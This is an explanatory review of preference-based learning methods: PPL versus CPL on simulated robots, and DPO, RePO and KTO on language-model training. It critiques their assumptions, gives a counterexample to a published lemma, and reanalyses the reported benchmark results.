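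The algorithms also differ in a way that has little to do with who produced the behaviour. With pseudo-labels and a short look-ahead, PPL is almost the same as CPL at twice the temperature. Ignoring λ, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.98 when α times the difference in log-probabilities is about 4. At α = 0.1, this requires a difference of 40 under CPL but only about 20 under PPL.

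CPL therefore keeps moving the policy away from rejected actions after PPL has mostly stopped. If the label was wrong, those actions may have been good. This explanation would fit both the collapse on Bin Picking and CPL's poor results compared with SFT, but nobody has tested it.

The change of data probably explains much of the change in scores, since both algorithms' scores usually rose or fell together. Dropout and the effective temperature are more likely explanations for CPL's extra losses. Running CPL on the new data with dropout restored, and again with the steps after success removed, would show how much each change matters.

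### With and without policy labels

The most direct test of policy labels compares PPL with PPL-deterministic, a version that uses pseudo-labels instead. Cho and colleagues tested this version on the dense data and averaged the results over all six tasks.

Removing the true policy labels lowered performance only slightly on one-policy data, so most of PPL's lead over CPL there must come from something else, such as the extra weight on later actions. On mixed data, removing the labels lowered performance substantially. Cho and colleagues conclude that policy labels matter more as the behaviour policies become more diverse.

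This is the best evidence in the paper that labels help, but it has a simpler explanation than likelihood mismatch. In the full-divergence form of the loss, a label gives the learner information about how the behaviour policy tends to act, without the noise of a single sampled action. The better policy's segments should win more comparisons, so the labels move the learned policy toward the better policy's typical actions and away from the worse policy's. When all the data comes from one policy, both segments have the same label, and these two effects cancel in any state the segments share. Labels would then help more on mixed data even if every preference were consistent.

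The explanation depends on which form of the loss Cho and colleagues used. In the log-ratio form, labels change only the strength of each update, so a substantial gain from them would be surprising. The result therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the experiments used the full divergence.

As a check, SFT could imitate the average action of the policy behind each preferred segment instead of the noisy recorded action. If this closed much of the gap on mixed data, the labels would be useful mainly as cleaner demonstrations.

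### What the computed preferences measured

Likelihood mismatch arises only if the evaluator judges by what the actual driver will achieve rather than by the quality of the decision. The evaluator in these experiments was a program, so it should be possible to find out what rule it used.

Cho and colleagues' term "estimated regret" could mean either kind of regret, but they describe using one pretrained expert per task as the critic. A critic trained with an expert policy estimates the return if that expert takes over after the action, so this gives V* − Q*, the optimal-advantage regret. To calculate behaviour-policy regret, they would also have needed Q^π for each of the weaker policies, and they describe no critics for those policies.

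If the labels did follow optimal-advantage regret, a given segment received the same score whether the 20% policy or the 50% policy had produced it. The preferences then contained none of the contradictions in the shortcut example, and CPL had the correct preference model, apart from noise. PPL outperformed CPL even though its preference model was wrong. That result is still useful to a developer who wants a better robot, but it can't show that PPL works by correcting likelihood mismatch.

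If the labels instead followed behaviour-policy regret, PPL had the correct model and CPL didn't, even on one-policy data. PPL's wins would then show that it works when its assumption holds. Hejna and colleagues' original tests likewise used labels that fit CPL's assumption. Under either possibility, the results are not evidence of how people judge robots.

A developer could test the mismatch argument by labelling the same segments twice, once with each kind of regret, and training both algorithms on each set of labels. If the argument is right, PPL's lead should be much larger with labels based on behaviour-policy regret, especially on mixed data.

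### Learning while collecting new behaviour

Cho and colleagues also tested PPL online on five of the six tasks, with the program running and labelling its own policies. They left out Bin Picking, where PPL had its largest lead over CPL in the offline tests.

Training started from scratch and lasted a million steps in the simulator. Every 1,000 steps, the program collected new comparisons and updated the policy:

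1. It chose two policies, the newest one and another picked at random from the last 25.
2. It drew three times as many segments from the newest policy as it needed, ranked them by regret relative to the current policy, and kept the top third.
3. It drew segments from the other policy at random.
4. It labelled the pairs using the same method as Hejna and colleagues, then trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

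Rejected segments had full weight (λ = 1), because new behaviour keeps showing what happens when the policy drifts toward unfamiliar actions.

The only baseline was PEBBLE, a reward-based method that has an advantage because its policy explores the environment before it receives any feedback. Cho and colleagues gave PPL the same number of comparisons per task as the PEBBLE paper had used. PPL's success rates were similar to PEBBLE's, and it needed only 8.8% as many parameters.

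This shows that PPL can learn a task without recorded data, a reward network or its own critic, although an expert's critic still has to label the comparisons. PEBBLE's standard code normally uses the true reward to label pairs, so the two algorithms may have learned from different kinds of preferences.

Cho and colleagues didn't run CPL online, and they report the test with pseudo-labels only for the offline data, so we can't tell from their online results whether the policy labels made any difference. The labels may matter less online than in the mixed offline data, because the two policies in each pair were at most about 25,000 training steps apart. The stored comparisons covered a wider range, though, from the first clumsy attempts to the latest policy.

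More comparisons generally improved the results. Cho and colleagues also plotted success rates for look-aheads of 5, 10 and 20 steps, but did not conclude which was best. They found that online learning was quite sensitive to how the program chose its comparisons, so PPL's selection rule may have contributed to its success. A fair online test of CPL would have to use the same rule.

### Later comparisons

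No independent group seems to have published a replication of these experiments by October 2026. The closest is a MetaWorld comparison in *PAWS* (2026), which introduces an algorithm that learns an advantage function from segment comparisons. The comparison includes P-IQL, CPL and "CPL+KL", a baseline the paper describes as related to PPL. Results for a related baseline can't replace a test of PPL itself, particularly when the open question is what the policy labels contribute.

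The data in *PAWS* come from policies of different quality, saved at intervals while an expert was learning. They are more varied than Cho and colleagues' mixed data, which come from two policies. But the preferences are computed from the best policy's log-probabilities for the recorded actions. If that policy is close to optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, these are optimal advantages divided by α. The labels therefore follow CPL's preference model and don't depend on which policy produced each segment, so this comparison can't test the mismatch argument either.

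Assmus and colleagues left CPL and PPL out of their robot tests of SP3O. They write that existing methods without a reward model either handle only single-step or deterministic tasks or don't use gradients. CPL and PPL are exceptions, since both use gradients and allow random transitions. A comparison would be informative because SP3O's preference model also depends on the policy that the evaluator is watching. However, SP3O doesn't learn from a fixed set of old recordings, so the comparison would have to be online, and nobody has yet published online results comparing CPL and PPL.

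## Carrying regret over to language models

Cho and colleagues tested behaviour-policy regret only on simulated robots. Writing text is simpler in one respect, because each action fully determines the next state, which is the text so far plus the chosen token (a word or part of a word). This is also true when the action is a whole step of reasoning, as some developers define it.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) assumes that both answers in a text comparison start from the same prompt and run to their end, after which there is no more reward. Under these conditions, partial return and optimal-advantage regret predict the same choices, as they do for two full runs through a maze from the same entrance.

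Choices between finished answers to one prompt therefore can't show whether people judge by reward or by optimal-advantage regret. The distinction matters for unfinished answers, for conversations with several turns, and for behaviour-policy regret, which counts mistakes the writer was likely to make.

### One algorithm, two justifications

Chatbot developers have often treated a whole answer as one action. Knox and colleagues (2023) examined this practice in InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2, among others. The developers train the chatbot to produce answers with a high learned value g, treating each turn as if the conversation ended there. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and colleagues object that nobody has explained this choice. If g is a reward, a chatbot should maximise its sum over the whole conversation.

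Suppose a user asks a vague question. Guessing what they meant earns a reward of 1 and ends the conversation. Asking for clarification earns 0 now and 3 on the next turn. If raters judge each reply by its immediate reward, g is 1 for guessing and 0 for asking, so the chatbot learns to guess. If they judge by optimal-advantage regret, g is −2 for guessing and 0 for asking, so the chatbot learns to ask. The code is the same either way, but choosing the highest g at each turn gives the best conversation only when raters judge by regret.

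In slides for a 2024 talk, Knox and colleagues hypothesize that raters judge by regret and that engineers apply the regret model without knowing it. This would explain why the method works, but their evidence about people comes from the delivery game, not from ratings of chatbots. If raters consider only the current turn, the same code produces a short-sighted chatbot. The two readings also lead to different algorithms if a developer wants a true reward function to sum over a conversation. Chance also affects outcomes in that setting, because the user's next message is part of the environment.

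### DPO and its reference policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids training a separate network for g. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of maximising reward while staying close to a reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x and a whole answer y, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x),

where α is the weight of the KL penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward:

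r(x,y) = α log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry rule. Replacing π* with the model being trained, π_θ, gives

loss = −log σ(α log [π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − α log [π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

The loss has no separate penalty for moving away from π_ref. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the ratios already contain the KL constraint. At α = 0.1, predicting a choice with probability 0.9 requires the preferred answer's ratio to be about 3.5 billion times the rejected one's. Over a 200-token answer, this amounts to raising each token's probability by only about 12%.

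The original method draws both answers from π_ref and asks people to compare them. If the data came from a model the developer doesn't have, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it as π_ref, to reduce the difference between π_ref and the model that produced the data.

### DPO's score as an advantage

The 2023 derivation treats an answer as a single action, although a language model writes one token at a time. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss from individual tokens. For each token a, written after text s and leading to text s′,

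α log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, since the choice of a determines s′. Summing over the tokens cancels every intermediate V*, as in the derivation of deterministic regret, and leaves the total reward minus V* of the prompt. V* of the prompt is the same for both answers, so DPO's score is both the sum of optimal advantages and, up to a constant, the total reward.

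Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any per-token reward, provided both answers start from the same prompt and finish. To look for signs that a trained model had learned which tokens mattered, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of whole summaries of Reddit posts. They then inserted two errors into a summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The wrong words received lower scores, while the scores of the other words changed little. This is encouraging but rests on a handful of examples.

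The result complicates the contrast that Kim and colleagues draw between reward maximisation and regret minimisation, because DPO already scores finished answers by optimal-advantage regret. Their algorithm adds the behaviour policy.

### Regret-based Preference Optimization

Kim and colleagues call their algorithm Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO). It adapts the formula of Cho and colleagues to training with a reference policy:

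behaviour-policy regret = −α log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + α D(π||π*; s,a).

Here π is the policy that generated the text, and D is the sequential KL divergence. The loss uses the contrastive KL regularisation that Cho and colleagues introduced, but replaces CPL's log-probability with DPO's ratio.

RePO estimates D at each token by averaging log[π(a|s)/π_θ(a|s)] over all the remaining tokens in the recorded answer, whereas the robot algorithm used only the next L steps. Another version, RePO_det, uses pseudo-labels, which remove π from the calculation. Developers need this version when they don't know which model wrote the answers, or when that model splits text into tokens differently from the model being trained.

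Averaging over the remaining tokens gives the end of an answer much more weight. The last token appears in the average for every earlier token, and near the end each average contains only a few tokens. If the program applies the formula to every token of a 200-token answer, log π_θ has these weights:

| Token | DPO | RePO and RePO_det |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 101st | 1 | 1.7 |
| 200th | 1 | 6.9 |

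The last tokens of a mathematical solution usually contain the final answer, so RePO could do well in mathematics because it gives the answer more weight, whether or not regret describes people's preferences. Training DPO with the same token weights would test this.

Pseudo-labels also cause a problem that didn't arise with robot segments of equal length. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the untrained model gives each recorded token a probability of 0.74. At the start of training, DPO's score difference is zero. RePO_det's score difference is about −30 at α = 1, the setting Kim and colleagues used, because the preferred answer's score includes 100 more negative log-probabilities. The pair then produces the strongest possible update, while a pair with the lengths reversed produces almost none.

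### Foresight and counterfactual thinking

Cho and colleagues' reason for using regret depends on random transitions, which text doesn't have, so Kim and colleagues needed a different one. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue, and judge decisions by imagining what else could have happened. In one of their examples, decision A yields a higher reward than decision B, but A could easily have turned out badly, while B would have gone well regardless. They expect that people will often prefer B.

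This is a reason to judge the decision instead of the outcome, but optimal-advantage regret already does that. Behaviour-policy regret also requires raters to imagine how this particular writer would have continued. That may be natural with text, where only the writer's own later choices could have changed the outcome, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether raters do it.

For finished answers, using the behaviour policy to compute regret can even make the score worse. Suppose two models set up a problem in the same way and then do a calculation, which the strong model gets right 90% of the time and the weak one 30%. A correct answer is worth 10. Suppose also that both get it right and write identical solutions. Ignoring the KL terms, the set-up step has a regret of 10 − 9 = 1 for the strong model and 10 − 3 = 7 for the weak one. Behaviour-policy regret therefore predicts that a judge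 comparing the two identical texts will prefer the strong model's with a probability of 0.998.

RePO's estimator produces a different error because it uses the probability that each model assigned to the recorded calculation. The weak model assigned it only 0.3, so the weak model's copy seems to involve less divergence and scores higher by α log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1 at α = 1.

### Whether DPO assumes on-policy data

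Kim and colleagues claim that DPO treats its data as on-policy, meaning written by the model being trained, because RePO's score becomes DPO's when the data is on-policy. This shows that DPO is a special case of their formula, but not that DPO depends on the assumption. The 2024 derivation gets DPO's score from partial return without reference to who wrote the answers.

The original recipe isn't on-policy in this sense either, because the answers come from π_ref and the model moves away from π_ref as it trains. It still matters whether the data resemble what the model writes, because with a limited number of comparisons DPO can learn little about kinds of answers missing from the data. Rafailov and colleagues fitted π_ref to the preferred answers for this reason.

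### An error in Lemma 6.1

Kim and colleagues also argue that regret has a useful built-in bias toward complete solutions. Their Lemma 6.1 concerns a policy π and a verifier, a program that checks final answers. The lemma states that the regret of an accepted final output is no greater than the average regret of what π might write at an earlier point, provided that ε ≥ 0, where

ε = KL(π||π_ref) − KL(π||π*).

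The condition means that the writer is at least as close to the optimal policy as to the reference policy.

The proof first shows that the final output's regret is zero or negative, assuming that the optimal policy gives this output at least as much probability as the reference policy does. It then writes the average regret at the earlier point as

α KL(π||π*) − α KL(π||π_ref) + α E[D].

The first two terms in the proof sum to −αε by the definition of ε, not to αε as labeled. They are therefore zero or negative under the lemma's condition, so the proof's conclusion that the total is positive doesn't follow.

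A small example shows that the lemma itself is false as stated. Suppose a solution begins with a choice between a right and a wrong approach, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. After the right approach, only one final answer is possible, and the verifier accepts it. With α = 1 and a reward of 2.2 for the accepted answer, the optimal policy chooses the right approach 90% of the time. If the writer is this optimal policy, ε is 0.37, so the condition holds. The final answer has a regret of 0 because no other answer was possible. The average regret of the first step is −0.37, which is lower than the final answer's regret and so contradicts the lemma.

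The inequality holds if E[D], the writer's expected future divergence from the optimal policy, is at least ε. It also holds if ε ≤ 0, but that reverses the condition's meaning, since the writer must then be at least as close to the reference policy as to the optimal one. Kim and colleagues defend their condition as natural for solutions that reach an accepted answer, but this defence doesn't apply to either replacement. It isn't clear whether they have published a correction. The theoretical argument for a bias toward complete solutions depends on the lemma, but the regret formula, the loss and the experiments don't.

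### Results on general questions

Kim and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 16,000 pairs of answers to general questions. For each question, four other Qwen models wrote one answer each. GPT-5-mini, rather than human raters, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for following instructions, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one, and the researchers picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

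The most important baseline is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer instead of a comparison between answers. It uses the same log-ratio as DPO, but raises the scores of good answers and lowers those of bad ones relative to a common reference point. KTO is modeled on a psychological theory in which losses can weigh more than gains. These experiments weighted good and bad answers equally, so any advantage KTO had did not come from weighting losses more heavily.

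Other language models also judged the results. On AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, RePO had the highest win rate at both model sizes. With the 1.7B model, it won 43.7% of comparisons, against 38.9% for KTO and 25.8% for DPO. With the 4B model, it won 60.1%, against less than 56% for KTO and 33.9% for DPO. Longer answers account for part of RePO's lead. After an adjustment for length, the 1.7B model's win rate fell by 7 points with RePO, 4 with KTO and 2 with DPO.

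KTO did better on most of the other measures. GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard, where scores are win rates in percent, and both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 graded the MT-Bench answers.

| Model | Method | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4.1 | MT-Bench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | DPO | 23.4 | 6.00 | 4.81 |
| | KTO | 30.4 | 6.92 | 5.32 |
| | RePO | 27.1 | 6.88 | 5.43 |
| | RePO_det | 26.6 | 6.89 | 5.16 |
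| 4B | DPO | 44.5 | 6.79 | 5.74 |
| | KTO | 63.9 | 8.22 | 6.93 |
| | RePO | 60.1 | 8.09 | 6.78 |
| | RePO_det | 59.9 | 8.18 | 6.97 |

RePO consistently outperforms DPO here but is roughly level with KTO, so Kim and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms existing baselines" does not hold for KTO. KTO's results also weaken their conclusion that modelling behaviour policies is important, because KTO does not use the behaviour policy. The judge that labelled the training data was given only the question and the answers, without the names of the models that wrote them, so it could not directly account for a model's likely future mistakes.

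True policy labels raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 2 points with the smaller model and nearly 5 with the larger. On the other measures, RePO_det was about as good and sometimes better.

### Results in mathematics

For mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem from the training sets of GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave 63,000 pairs according to their appendix and 69,000 according to the main text. Likelihood mismatch can't arise in these data because one model wrote all the solutions and their correctness doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

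The table shows the average percentage of problems solved over five rounds of sampled answers. The rounds measure the randomness in answering, but not how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained each model.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | MATH500 | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | DPO | 76.1 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 25.0 | 15.1 |
| | KTO | 79.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 30.0 | 16.4 |
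| | RePO | 79.3 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| | RePO_det | 79.2 | 52.3 | 52.8 | 30.5 | 20.0 |
| 4B | DPO | 87.7 | 56.3 | 57.2 | 35.5 | 24.6 |
| | KTO | 91.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 43.5 | 26.8 |
| | RePO | 89.4 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 38.0 | 21.7 |
| | RePO_det | 89.5 | 64.0 | 63.7 | 45.0 | 21.4 |

KTO was best in seven of the ten combinations of model and test. RePO's clearest win was on Minerva with the smaller model. Its lead on AMC23 was only about one of the test's 40 problems.

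In the main results, where each model gave its single most likely answer, RePO or RePO_det led on four of the five tests with the 1.7B model but only on GSM8K with the 4B model. At 4B, KTO led on MATH, MATH500 and AMC23, and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, led on Minerva.

The comparison with DPO is also uneven. In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for RePO and RePO_det. These two used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for all the baselines, so DPO may have been undertrained. The experiments on general questions are fairer in this respect because all the methods used the same learning rate.

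### Solutions with the ending removed

To test the bias toward complete solutions, Kim and colleagues removed the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions, including the answer. They paired each shortened solution with the original, marked the original as preferred, and added about 30,000 such pairs to the training data. If RePO already had the bias, the extra pairs should help it less than they help DPO.

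| Model | Method | GSM8K without extra pairs | GSM8K with extra pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | DPO | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| | RePO | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| 4B | DPO | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| | RePO | 90.6 | 91.0 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but a simpler explanation also fits the pattern. The extra pairs enlarged the data by about 50%, which gave DPO more training at its low learning rate. RePO learned faster and may have had little left to gain. DPO's starting scores are also lower than in the main results, where it reached 77.3 and 87.9 without the extra pairs. DPO's scores with the extra pairs are less than one point above those figures.

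The regret score doesn't clearly imply the bias either. Regret adds up over the steps of a solution, and in ordinary reinforcement learning no step has negative regret. Removing the end therefore can't raise the total, so the shortened solution should score at least as high as the complete one. With a KL penalty, good final tokens can have negative regret, so the complete solution may score higher. A direct test would give trained models new pairs of complete and shortened solutions and count how often each method scored the complete one higher.

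### Learning from another model's answers

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B models on solutions that Qwen had written. Because Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, they used RePO_det. With the base model, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions, RePO_det scored highest on GSM8K, MATH and MATH500, narrowly ahead of KTO. KTO scored highest on AMC23 and Minerva.

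The results for the instruction-trained model show better what can go wrong with another model's data:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 82.0 | 42.2 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 77.6 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| RPO | 84.2 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| KTO | 84.6 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| RePO_det | 80.4 | 46.5 | 47.4 |

DPO lowered the model's scores on all three tests, while Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), which adds an imitation term to DPO's loss, raised them. RePO_det gave the largest gains on MATH and MATH500 but lowered the score on GSM8K.

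Likelihood mismatch can't explain DPO's losses, because the labels record whether each answer is correct. A more likely cause is the drift that also affects CPL, in which both answers in a pair lose probability to answers that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that some of this decline is unavoidable. The average of the score α log(π_θ/π_ref) over answers from π_ref is −α KL(π_ref||π_θ), so it falls as soon as the model moves away from π_ref. If π_ref imitates the preferred answers, their probability falls on average too. Training on another model's answers probably makes the problem worse, since they provide less information about the answers the learner would write itself.

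An imitation term, a reference policy fitted to the data, and new comparisons of the model's own answers all address this lack of coverage. Policy labels address a different problem, in which an evaluator judges the same text differently depending on who will continue it. New comparisons could help with both problems if the evaluator expects the current model to continue the text, because the writer and the learner are then the same. RePO_det can't correct for differences between writers, because it treats every recorded token as certain whichever model wrote it. Its gains on MATH must come from something else in the loss, perhaps the greater weight on the end of each solution or the extra log-probabilities, which reward imitation of preferred answers.

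The experiments therefore do not test the case that Kim and colleagues designed their argument for, in which evaluators compare unfinished reasoning by different writers and imagine how each writer will continue. Researchers could test it with the Math-Shepherd method, by having a strong and a weak model complete the same unfinished solutions and training on both sets of grades. If policy labels correct for the writer, RePO should beat RePO_det when the label names the model that completed the solution, and lose that advantage when the labels are shuffled.
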